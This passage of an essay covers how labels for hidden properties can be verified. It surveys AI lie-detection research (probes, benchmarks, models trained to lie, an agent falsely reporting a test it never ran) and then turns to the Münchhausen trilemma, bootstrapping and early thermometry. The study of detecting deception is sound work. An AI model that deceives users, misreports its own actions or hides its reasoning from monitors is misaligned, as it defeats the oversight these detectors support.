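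EleutherAI's main method was a kind of fact-checking. A smaller, trusted model answered the question from its own knowledge, then judged whether the suspect model's answer was false or misleading. This worked well on the competition's examples, but the group wonders how far it counts as lie detection, since an honest mistake would look much the same. It also doubts that the method would work when the suspect model can answer questions that the trusted model cannot. People most need a detector in that situation, because they could not check the answers either.

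In a LessWrong forum discussion of Smith and colleagues' paper, a researcher who has worked on two sets of lie-detection tests defends labelling falsehoods. He argues that for many factual statements, one can measure whether a model believes them, and that this is useful to know whatever the model intended. He also praises the paper, and says that his team got the labels wrong in one of its studies until the DeepMind group pointed out the problem.

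Role play and changed beliefs still make lies hard to label, because both can produce a statement that contradicts the model's usual answer. A model can also mislead people without saying anything it believes to be false, for example by leaving out a failed test. Anthropic notes that a lie detector scores only assertions.

Even when a model makes plain assertions, a label can be wrong if it covers the wrong assertion. In another MASK scenario, a model speaks for a church with a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admits that they do, but invents the claims that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. MASK labels the reply honest because the model told the truth about what the staff know. Smith and colleagues had a language model judge whole transcripts instead. It often disagreed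 with MASK's labels, and when the researchers inspected these disagreements, they frequently sided with the judge. But using the judge's verdicts as the ground truth would guarantee it a perfect score.

### Written reasoning and trained liars

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. If it contains a plan to mislead the user, the label is seldom in doubt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used this to build 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify. They tested a probe, a simple classifier that works on the numbers inside a network, in this case as the model replies to the question "Did you lie?". *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses seven kinds of model with hidden goals to compare this probe with a newer one trained on 163,016 transcripts. The median AUROC was 0.75 for the older probe and 0.94 for the newer one.

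That comparison includes only lies whose written reasoning reveals the hidden goal, so it selects cases in much the same way as confessions do. A model that deceives without writing down its plan would count as honest, and a detector could score well by recognising reasoning about lies. Smith and colleagues accept these labels for current models, which have trouble carrying out complicated plans without writing them down. They expect the labels to become less reliable if future models can do more reasoning silently or in a code that people can't read.

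Developers can also train a model to lie about something specific, but they have to check that it believes what it says is false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might know that it is blue, might believe that it is green, or might produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and, for most, found only limited evidence that the models held the hidden beliefs. According to *Did you lie?*, the models' creators had usually verified only the models' behaviour. Earlier tests of detectors on these models are therefore hard to interpret, whether the detector succeeded or failed.

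Researchers have tried to implant a belief first, by training a model on many documents that treat it as true. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that this doesn't always work, especially for implausible beliefs. If the model admits its belief when asked, the lie is easy to detect and probably not very strategic, but if it never does, researchers have less reason to think that they implanted the belief. One solution is to choose beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, researchers have trained models to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, when giving advice, but to refuse to reveal this assumption.

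Models that admit their lies seem to be common. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built several kinds of models that make statements they believe are false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of this work, reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88 when researchers asked the models, in a separate conversation, to judge their own statements. This is a useful detector for these models, but it would be a poor one for a model that also lied when asked to judge its statements.

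### Cases from real use

Agents, models that run programs and edit files, may provide better evidence because what they do can contradict what they report. If an agent reports that it ran a test and the log shows that it didn't, the report is false. To label the report as deceptive, someone still has to rule out that the agent lost track of what it had done, or that training had rewarded confident reports. A speaker in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* says enough effort can reveal such lies, but examining one long coding transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars.

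*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses falsehoods that nobody constructed for an experiment. Some Chinese language models deny or distort politically sensitive facts, yet they occasionally answer the same questions correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. But a model that has learned to repeat an official answer may be doing so by habit rather than with intent to deceive.

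*AgentDecept* (2026) tests agents under pressure, and its labels record whether a judge considered the agent's conduct deceptive. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of ordinary turns, it caught 56.8% of falsification cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even a 2% false alarm rate may be too high for long tasks. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent would have about a 64% chance of triggering at least one in 50 turns.

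### Do the high scores survive a change of setting?

A detector trained on simple lies might still recognise strategic ones. Detectors can score very high on simple lies. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 90% accuracy in telling deceptive arguments from honest ones, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.999 for two models. Smith and colleagues object that, without confirmed examples of strategic deception, nobody can test whether such detectors recognise it. They don't claim that the detectors will fail.

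Researchers can test smaller changes, with mixed results. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five probes had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99 on one unfamiliar set of lies, but only 0.57 to 0.72 on a pool of others, where they caught 2% to 8% of the deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one type of true and false statement worked on other types, but did poorly when a model lied to please the user.

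von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what such probes learn. They asked models factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters who reject the facts, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. The assistant's answers were true and the characters' were false. However, a probe could separate them by noticing which instructions the model had received, just as a network can learn the camera instead of the patient's sex. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character's instructions.

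They then looked for other clues the probes might be using. In one test, the model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the false answer followed the instruction. The table gives results for five of the probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | AUROC, different instructions | AUROC, same instructions | AUROC, false answer follows the format |
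|---|---|---|---|
| Stories in which a character lies or tells the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Simple facts, including some where the instructions demand a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means that the probe almost always rated the false answer as more honest. It had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which usually accompanies lying in a model trained to be honest. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe in the table. They designed its training examples to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, but its 0.98 with the same instructions is real progress. They warn that it may depend on other clues they haven't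 identified.

These results don't show that the probes are better than people, because the questions have well-known answers. Anyone who knows that the Earth is round, for example, could label the flat-earther's answers correctly. A probe would be more valuable where people don't know the facts, but they would also have trouble checking whether it was right.

A single detector may also be the wrong goal. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and use a probe for each. This requires labelled examples of each kind, including strategic deception, for which Smith and colleagues say such examples are missing.

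### Hidden facts and unsettled concepts

Some labels are hard to get because the relevant fact is hidden. A suspect who says she was at home almost certainly knows whether that is true. A phone record or a witness could show whether she was there, even if no observer can tell from her face. Similarly, researchers can learn what a model says under neutral conditions by asking it more often and in more ways.

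Other labels are hard to get because the definition doesn't determine them. Suppose a user instructs a model to be a flat-earther, and it says that the Earth is flat. Everyone may agree about what happened and still disagree about the label:

| Property to detect | Does the answer have it? |
|---|---|
| The statement is false | Yes |
| It contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant | Yes |
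| The model believes the opposite while it plays the part | Disputed |
| The model is trying to mislead the user | Probably not, since the user chose the part |

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the ordinary assistant believes, so they label the answer a lie. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm users whatever its cause. The same label would be wrong for someone who wants to detect strategic deception. More transcripts or a better probe would not resolve this disagreement over the definition.

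The cases in the disputed row are the hardest to label. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that several descriptions of a model's beliefs may predict its behaviour equally well, and that there may be no further fact about which is correct. They compare this to a person who says she left her keycard at home but may have no belief about whether it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket.

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubts that the distinction between playing a deceiver and being one makes sense for language models. A human actor has her own personality to return to, but a language model learns to imitate many characters, and the helpful assistant may be only the most probable of them. The commenter suggests asking instead whether the model would stop playing the part if the stakes became high. That question has an answer, but it would be difficult to find without creating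 a situation the model took to be real.

Researchers can also leave out the doubtful cases. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), GPT-4o labelled each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. This is reasonable for studying clear cases, but the resulting scores don't measure how accurate a detector is on ambiguous ones. Human deception has ambiguous cases too. Bond and DePaulo point out that people rarely regard their own exaggerations, omissions and half-truths as lies.

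Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying helps, such as Werewolf, where a few players conceal their roles from the rest. Each should win about half the time. If one then receives a lie detector and wins more often, the detector must be providing useful information. Reliably detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55% would take about 800 games. But the detector might only have learned to recognise who is playing the werewolf, so researchers would have to repeat the test with other games.

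## Does the Münchhausen trilemma show that no label can be verified?

The most trustworthy labels so far came from outside the example, such as a log for an essay or a biopsy for a scan. But a biopsy can be wrong, so a doubter may ask how anyone knows it is right, and then ask the same about the answer. The Münchhausen trilemma is the argument that such questioning must continue forever, return to a claim already in doubt, or stop at an unsupported claim. If all three outcomes are failures, it may seem that nobody has ever verified a label.

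### The ancient and the modern version

The German philosopher Hans Albert named the trilemma in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968). Havlík (2025), in *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita*, sets out his reasoning. Anyone who demands a justification for everything must also demand one for each claim that serves as a reason, which leaves three options:

1. An infinite regress, in which every reason needs a further reason. Nobody can complete it, so it provides no secure foundation.
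2. A logical circle, in which people support a claim with something that itself needed support from that claim.
3. Breaking off at some point. This is always possible, but Albert considers it arbitrary and a form of dogmatism.

The trilemma is named after Baron Münchhausen, a teller of tall tales who claimed he had pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair.

The argument is ancient. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead people to suspend judgment. He credits them to "later sceptics", and another ancient author names Agrippa as their inventor. Two of the modes give reasons for doubt, namely that people disagree and that how a thing appears depends on who is looking and in what conditions. The other three, the regress, the circle and the unsupported assumption, block attempts to settle the doubt.

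Sextus, who probably lived in the second or third century, questioned whether belief is rational, while modern scepticism questions whether knowledge is possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains. His challenge is more serious for labels, because a developer doesn't have to be certain that a scan shows cancer but does need some reason to prefer the label "cancer" to the label "healthy".

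### Tracing a cancer label back

Suppose a hospital labels a scan "cancer" because a pathologist found cancer cells in tissue from the same spot. If someone asks why those cells count as cancer, the pathologist can cite studies that followed patients with such cells and found that many of their tumours spread. If someone doubts the studies, she can cite the hospital records behind them. Those records depend on other doctors' examinations, which depend on their training and equipment. Each answer can be questioned in turn, which is the regress in the trilemma, and in practice everyone soon runs out of answers or time.

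The circle is easier to overlook. Suppose the studies counted a death as a cancer death whenever the death certificate named cancer, and the doctors who signed the certificates had relied on the biopsies. The studies would then record many cancer deaths among patients with positive biopsies, partly because the doctors had used the biopsies to decide what to write.

The hospital could also declare biopsy its reference standard without justifying the choice. Sextus has three objections to this kind of assumption. Someone else could assume the opposite with equal right. If the assumption is true, taking it for granted makes it look suspicious. And if assuming things is acceptable, the hospital might as well assume its conclusion, that the scan shows cancer, and skip the biopsy.

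Havlík points out that most claims need several reasons at once, so the reasons rarely form a single line. The label on the scan is right only if the cells are cancerous, the needle reached the shadow, the laboratory didn't swap two samples and the clerk entered the result correctly. Because these reasons branch like a tree, people can check each branch separately. For example, a DNA test can show that the tissue came from the right patient, even if experts still disagree about what the cells mean.

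### Correct cases or a correct test?

Choosing a test also seems circular. To find out whether a cancer test works, researchers need patients known to have cancer and others known not to have it. But to find out which patients have cancer, they need a test that works.

Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) explains it with a comparison from Descartes. People can sort good apples from bad ones because they know how a good apple looks and tastes. To sort true beliefs from false ones, they need a good method, but they can recognise a good method only by seeing that it picks out true beliefs. Chisholm reduces the problem to two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know it. A sceptic claims that nobody can answer either question without first answering the other, so nobody can answer either.

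Chisholm describes two other ways to respond. A "methodist" adopts a test and accepts its results. For cancer, this would mean trusting the microscope from the start. Chisholm objects that adopting such a general rule before looking at any cases is arbitrary. A "particularist" begins with cases that seem clear and looks for a test that sorts them correctly. Researchers could start with patients whose tumours visibly grew and spread, and with people who stayed healthy for twenty years. If certain cells appear in nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, they can use those cells to classify patients whose diagnosis is less clear.

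Chisholm prefers particularism, which resembles what researchers do. It doesn't require anyone to see the property in the examples that the detector will get. Researchers can identify the clear cases in some other way, here from the later course of the disease. But the clear cases may differ from the difficult ones, so a test that recognises advanced tumours might miss small ones. Confessed lies may likewise differ from lies that nobody discovers.

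Chisholm admits that particularism also rests on an assumption. He writes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", meaning that each response takes for granted something its opponents deny. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, particularists have no reasons for their starting point beyond the starting point itself, so their difficulty goes beyond failing to persuade opponents. But the sceptic also relies on an assumption, that nobody can answer one of the two questions without first answering the other.

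### Three places to look for support

Foundationalists accept that chains of reasons end, and argue that some beliefs don't need support from other beliefs. Chisholm's examples include beliefs about how things seem. If a pathologist seems to see a dark, irregular nucleus, it is evident to her that she seems to see one, and it would be odd to ask her for proof. But this belief is about her experience, while the label is about a patient. To connect them, Chisholm presumes that the senses can be trusted unless something about the occasion gives reason to doubt them. He concedes that his first formulations of this principle are too permissive and would need many more conditions. Albert would call the principle another dogma, and Sextus would ask why we should accept it rather than its opposite.

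Coherentists think that beliefs can support one another without resting on a foundation. For example, a tumour would explain why a patient has a shadow on a scan, abnormal cells, a rise in a blood marker and later growth of the shadow, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. Any one of these findings could be mistaken, and the others would still support the diagnosis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of coherentism in which people add, drop and reweigh beliefs until they reach the best overall explanation, so any starting belief can be revised.

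The usual objection to coherentism is that beliefs can be coherent but false, as when the judges mistook ornate prose for machine writing. Coherentists can answer that the judges' verdicts are only part of what people believe, and that a log of who wrote each essay would contradict them. This seems right, but then beliefs are supported by evidence that could have contradicted them, rather than by coherence itself.

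Infinitists, of whom Peter Klein is the best known, accept the endless series of reasons. They hold that a belief is justified if a further reason is always available and no reason repeats. A person only has to give enough reasons to answer the doubts that have actually been raised. Critics reply that people don't have infinitely many reasons. They also argue that if each reason gets its credibility only from the next, there may be nothing to make any of them credible.

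Infinitists can partly answer the second point using probability. Suppose each claim in a series has a 98% chance of being true if the claim supporting it is true, and a 60% chance if that claim is false. If the claim five steps away from the label is certainly true, the label has a 96.8% chance of being right. If that distant claim is certainly false, the chance is still 96.0%. Each step multiplies the difference by 0.38, so distant claims barely affect the label's chance of being right. But the figures of 98% and 60% also need to be justified, which starts another series of reasons.

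### Doing without certainty

Albert concluded that people should stop looking for certain justification and expose their beliefs to criticism instead. Like Karl Popper, whose philosophy he adopted, he was a fallibilist, meaning that he thought any belief might be mistaken. On this view, people may stop asking for reasons wherever they like, provided that they are willing to start again when a problem appears. A hospital can use biopsy labels in this way if it also checks them for errors, such as by asking a second pathologist or following the patients for several years.

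This fits how people discover labelling mistakes. The researchers who found that ImageNet's "Saharan horned viper" was an American sidewinder had better evidence than there was for the old label. They had no final proof that the photographer worked in Utah, and they could have changed their minds again.

The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel objected that criticism cannot replace justification because it already depends on justified principles, including the rules of argument. Havlík reports that Albert dismissed this and compared Apel's search for ultimate foundations to the baron's escape from the swamp. But the objection also applies in practice, since a second biopsy can overturn the first only if somebody has a reason to trust it more. And if surviving many tests is a reason to believe a label, then the label has some positive justification, even if it falls short of proof.

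Reliabilism avoids the regress in another way. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* gives a basic version, on which a belief is justified if it results from a highly reliable process and the person has no evidence that undermines it. The person doesn't have to prove that the process is reliable. If biopsies are in fact nearly always right, a pathologist is justified in believing the result even if she has never read a validation study. This seems sensible for ordinary perception, since a child can know there is a cat in the room without knowing how vision works.

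However, a developer wants to know which processes are reliable, and she can't learn that from reliabilism alone. Reliabilism may also make the question too easy to answer.

### A detector that certifies itself

Jonathan Vogel (2000) made this objection with a story about a driver called Roxanne, which Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, goes through in detail. Her car's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and never checks. Each day she reasons as follows:

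1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.

After many days she concludes that the gauge has always been right and must be reliable. According to basic reliabilism, each step is justified. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. The remaining steps are simple logic and generalisation. Yet she has never compared the gauge with anything except itself. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

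A developer could do the same with a cancer detector by running it on 1,000 scans, saving its verdicts as labels and scoring those verdicts against the labels. The table shows the results she would get with these labels and with labels from biopsies. It assumes that half of the scans show cancer and that any mistakes in the biopsies are unrelated to the detector's.

| Detector | Score against its own saved verdicts | Score against perfect biopsies | Score against biopsies that are right 90% of the time |
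|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Right 80% of the time | 100% | 80% | 74% |
| A coin | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Running each detector again would show that the coin is unreliable, because many of its results would change. It would not reveal the errors of the detector that is always wrong, or of a program that consistently reports tumours based on the scanner's make.

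Titelbaum thinks such reasoning is faulty because Roxanne knows in advance that she will find no evidence against the gauge, whatever it reads. If this procedure could justify her belief that the gauge is reliable when it is, she could gain support for that belief without risking evidence against it. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing made-up ones if he has none. The stories cannot settle the question even if they are true, because the king would have heard something similar either way.

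Bayesian reasoning, which uses probabilities to calculate how far evidence should change a belief, leads to the same conclusion. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues that Bayesian tools can solve some of reliabilism's most pressing problems. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that her detector is 80% accurate or no better than a coin flip. The detector would score perfectly against its own verdicts in either case, so a perfect score leaves the probability that it is 80% accurate at 50%.

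Suppose she compares the detector with biopsies of ten patients and it agrees with eight. If the biopsies are right 90% of the time, this result is about six times as likely with the 80% detector as with a coin, and the probability that she has the better detector rises to 86%. If the biopsies were infallible, it would rise to 87%. So in this example, certainty about the labels would add only about one percentage point. It matters far more that the biopsies could have disagreed with the detector.

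Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that she goes wrong before she draws any conclusion about the gauge, by trusting its fuel readings with no reason to think it reliable. His other example is a visitor to an island where knights answer questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes him. But a knave would also have said "yes", and the visitor had no reason to believe the stranger about anything. On this view, an unchecked detector's verdicts are unsuitable as labels for any purpose, including training another detector.

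Such a strict rule may leave us unable to justify trusting our senses. Stewart Cohen showed that bootstrapping is a problem not only for reliabilism but for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has a reason to think it reliable. Human senses seem to be sources of this kind. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses Cohen's story of buying a red table for his son, who worries that the table may be white with red lights shining on it. The father could answer that it looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. This reasoning is obviously too easy. But if nobody may trust colour vision until they have shown it to be reliable, it is hard to see how anyone could begin to show that. For this reason, James Van Cleve argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will lead to scepticism.

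Some philosophers take a middle position. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that modest restrictions on Roxanne's type of reasoning, rather than a complete ban, are enough to block the objection to reliabilism. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, is mostly optimistic that we can justify claims that a source of belief is reliable, even though such attempts are often circular. Developers can reject a self-scored test without settling this dispute. A dipstick would give Roxanne information about the tank that doesn't come from the gauge, just as a biopsy gives information about a patient that doesn't come from the scan.

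### Why the trilemma does not single out hidden properties

The trilemma denies final proof to every label, whereas the sceptical argument about the folder of essays singled out properties that people cannot recognise. If someone labels a photograph "cat", a doubter can ask how she knows that it shows a cat, why she trusts her eyes, and so on. A doubter can also question the rules of arithmetic behind the claim that 8,633 equals 89 times 97. The trilemma therefore cannot show that labels for hidden properties are *less* verifiable than other labels.

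Labels for hidden properties usually depend on perception, though not of the item being labelled. Nobody can see a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina, but somebody could see it at birth and wrote it down. Similarly, anyone can read in the log that a machine wrote an essay, even though nobody can see this from the text. So even if perception is a better stopping point than a long series of records and tests, as Chisholm's kind of foundationalism suggests by giving the senses a special status, these labels can usually be traced back to perception.

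More steps give more opportunities for error. If a label depends on five steps and each goes right 99% of the time, as few as 95% of the labels may be right. Labels that depend on fewer steps differ from these only in degree, and people can measure the difference by checking the steps. A label that depends on more steps can also be far more accurate than one made by looking at the example. Medical records, for example, give patients' sex far more accurately than ophthalmologists could judge it from the retina before they were trained to do so.

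The sceptic's own evidence depends on labels. To show that ophthalmologists did little better than guessing, researchers had to know which photographs came from men. Studies of how badly people recognise machine-written text also depend on knowing which texts came from machines. Someone who rejects all labels because they lack final proof must also give up the finding that people cannot detect these properties, which is the second step of the sceptical argument.

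A follower of Sextus could reply that he uses this finding without endorsing it, only to show that his opponents' beliefs conflict. But their beliefs don't conflict by their own standards, because opponents who accept the finding also accept the records that produced it, and those records are independent labels.

### When the test and the answer key share a source

The trilemma is more useful for finding faults in particular tests. The self-scored detector is an extreme case, because its verdicts are also the answer key. More often, the verdicts and the answer key overlap only partly, in which case the score may look believable.

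Suppose a hospital tests a cancer detector on 1,000 scans, using a pathologist's reports as the answer key, and the pathologist can see the detector's results. In 800 cases the tissue is easy to read and her report is correct. In the other 200 it is ambiguous, so she copies the detector's result. A detector that answers at random will agree with about 400 of the first 800 reports and all of the other 200, for a score of 60%. A detector that is right 80% of the time will score 84%. If the pathologist couldn't see the results and guessed at random in the ambiguous cases, the same detectors would score 50% and 74%.

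The remedy is to hide the detector's verdicts from her, which we can do without answering Sextus. Titelbaum complains that philosophers often call for an independent check without explaining what makes it independent. When we test a detector, independence means that whatever makes the detector wrong doesn't also make the label wrong in the same way. Roxanne may rely on her eyesight to read both the dipstick and the gauge, but a fault in the gauge doesn't change the level on the dipstick.

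The medical records of patients' sex meet this condition well. They existed before anyone trained a network on the retinal photographs, so the network's mistakes could not have affected them. The labels for the admissions essays may not meet it, because they came from a detector that could share the officers' mistakes.

If a detector and its answer key share a source of error, testing one against the other can hide the detector's mistakes. If a scanner and a biopsy laboratory both tend to miss the same small tumours, the answer key will list no tumour in those cases, and the test will count the detector's misses as correct. A shared weakness that everyone already understands, such as needing electricity, doesn't cause this problem. If both lose power, neither produces a result, so no label is wrong.

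### What a sceptic can still maintain

A sceptic can argue that nobody has proved any label beyond all possible doubt. Fallibilists agree, and a developer loses little by agreeing too, because she needs labels that are right often enough and whose mistakes are sufficiently unrelated to the detector's. Neither condition requires certainty. She estimates how often the labels are right from other evidence, which she could also question.

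If Sextus refuses to accept any observation, record or rule of reasoning until someone justifies it without relying on any other, nobody can give him a reason to prefer the label "cancer" to "healthy". Chisholm admits that he cannot refute such a sceptic without assuming that people know some things. But this deeper challenge applies to all beliefs, so it gives a hospital no reason to distrust its biopsies more than its other evidence.

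Developers should worry about narrower doubts, such as whether two apparently independent sources share an influence that nobody has noticed, as the death certificates and biopsies did. They can investigate each influence that somebody suggests, but they cannot list every possible one. Comparing sources that work in very different ways makes a shared fault less likely, and the history of scientific instruments has many examples of this.

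A sceptic can also claim that for a particular property, nobody has an adequate independent source. This may be true of strategic deception by AI systems, where Smith and colleagues found that none of the five workarounds they considered was enough on its own. That claim depends on what researchers can find out about a model's beliefs and aims, so better methods could overturn it, but no method could give a label the final proof that the trilemma rules out.

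## How can an instrument be trusted when nothing better exists to check it against?

A biopsy can be used to check a scan because hospitals already have reasons to trust biopsies more than scans. Early users of thermometers, around 1600, had no such check, because the only other way to judge temperature was to touch things. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists came to trust thermometers anyway. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces many of the measurements he discusses.

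### Three thermometers that disagree

A simple thermometer is a liquid in a narrow glass tube. Its maker marks the level in melting ice as 0 and the level in boiling water as 100, then divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps. All such thermometers must agree at 0 and 100, but they disagree in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
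| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Equal steps are correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount with every degree. To test this for mercury, someone would have to record its level at several known temperatures, but they would already need a thermometer they could trust to know those temperatures.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws"). To measure a quantity *X* that they cannot observe directly, such as temperature, people observe another quantity *Y*, such as the height of the mercury, and calculate *X* with a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). Testing the law requires knowing both *X* and *Y*, but they have no separate way of finding *X*. A developer without labels has the same problem when her detector gives scores for a hidden property.

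In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should settle halfway between them, at 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. In a mixture calculated to be 40 degrees, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was best.

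However, De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, and nobody could test that without a thermometer either. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied they were cooler. De Luc's results therefore favoured mercury only for people who already accepted his assumption about water.

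### From touch to fixed points

The first standard for checking temperature instruments was touch. Thermoscopes, early instruments with no numerical scale, showed whether something was getting warmer or colder, and people had reason to trust them because the readings generally matched what they felt.

Touch sometimes fails, though. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the lukewarm water. *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics* (Christensen, 2014) reports Ernst Heinrich Weber's 1846 explanation that the body senses how much an object's temperature differs from the skin's.

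People can trust an instrument because it generally agrees with touch and still use it to overrule touch in some cases. If the same water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, touch must be wrong, even if nobody owns a thermoscope. Under Chang's "principle of respect", a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but may contradict it in places. Nobody would have accepted a thermoscope that showed snow as hotter than a fire. Agreement with touch is evidence that an instrument puts things in roughly the right order, but it can't show that the steps on the scale are equal or rule out errors too small to feel.

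To compare readings from different places, people also needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693, Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standards. Candidates included the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear when held still. A thermoscope is enough to test these, because the experimenter only has to see whether the liquid returns to the same level each time.

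Boiling water was a poor fixed point for thermometers, according to the NYU notes on Chang's first chapter. De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then did not boil until it reached 112.2°C. In 1812, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the temperature of the steam instead. François Marcet's experiments in 1842 supported him, since the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C even when the water was above 105°C.

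Around 1880, John Aitken discovered that steam without dust can stay steam below the temperature at which it usually condenses. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air is dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. Earlier thermometers were still usable because their makers had all worked in dusty air, but the makers had relied on the dust without knowing it. Repeating a measurement shows that the result is stable in the conditions people have tried, but it can mislead them about other conditions.

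### Do instruments of one type agree?

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a test that required almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, two thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same situation. He called this comparability. The table gives some of his results for two mercury thermometers, one made of crystal and one of ordinary glass, and for two air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of air. He filled the air thermometers to different densities. He tested the two pairs at slightly different temperatures.

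| Approximate temperature | Mercury thermometers | Difference | Air thermometers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 150.40 and 149.80 | 0.60 | 155.99 and 155.82 | 0.17 |
| 200°C | 201.25 and 199.70 | 1.55 | 212.25 and 212.27 | 0.02 |
| 250°C | 253.00 and 250.05 | 2.95 | 239.17 and 239.21 | 0.04 |
| 350°C | 360.50 and 354.00 | 6.50 | 339.68 and 339.39 | 0.29 |

Mercury thermometers disagree because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out, he had shown that they were more consistent than the alternatives, not that they were correct.

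Instruments of the same type can agree with each other and all be wrong. Water shrinks as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C, so identical water thermometers could agree perfectly while all showing that the temperature was falling when it was rising. Regnault's test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't prove that the remaining type is accurate. It also might not have left him with a single type to choose, if none had passed or if several had passed and disagreed with one another. At about 320°C, a thermometer he filled with another gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer. Comparing air thermometers only with each other could not have shown which gas was right.

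The test also assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and he thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify it. Regnault's reasoning ends at an unsupported assumption, which is one of the three outcomes in the Münchhausen trilemma. But this assumption is much weaker than De Luc's, since it doesn't depend on how heat works.

Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly mattered, and because mercury thermometers differ little at low temperatures. Serious errors from the mercury thermometers would also probably have made the final readings agree less well.

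### Correcting a standard with its own readings

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on mercury, air or any other substance, as the NYU notes on his work explain. He based it on the theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest to something cold. For an ideal engine, the ratio of heat taken in to heat given off depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of. Thomson eventually defined absolute temperature so that the temperatures have this same ratio:

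*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂

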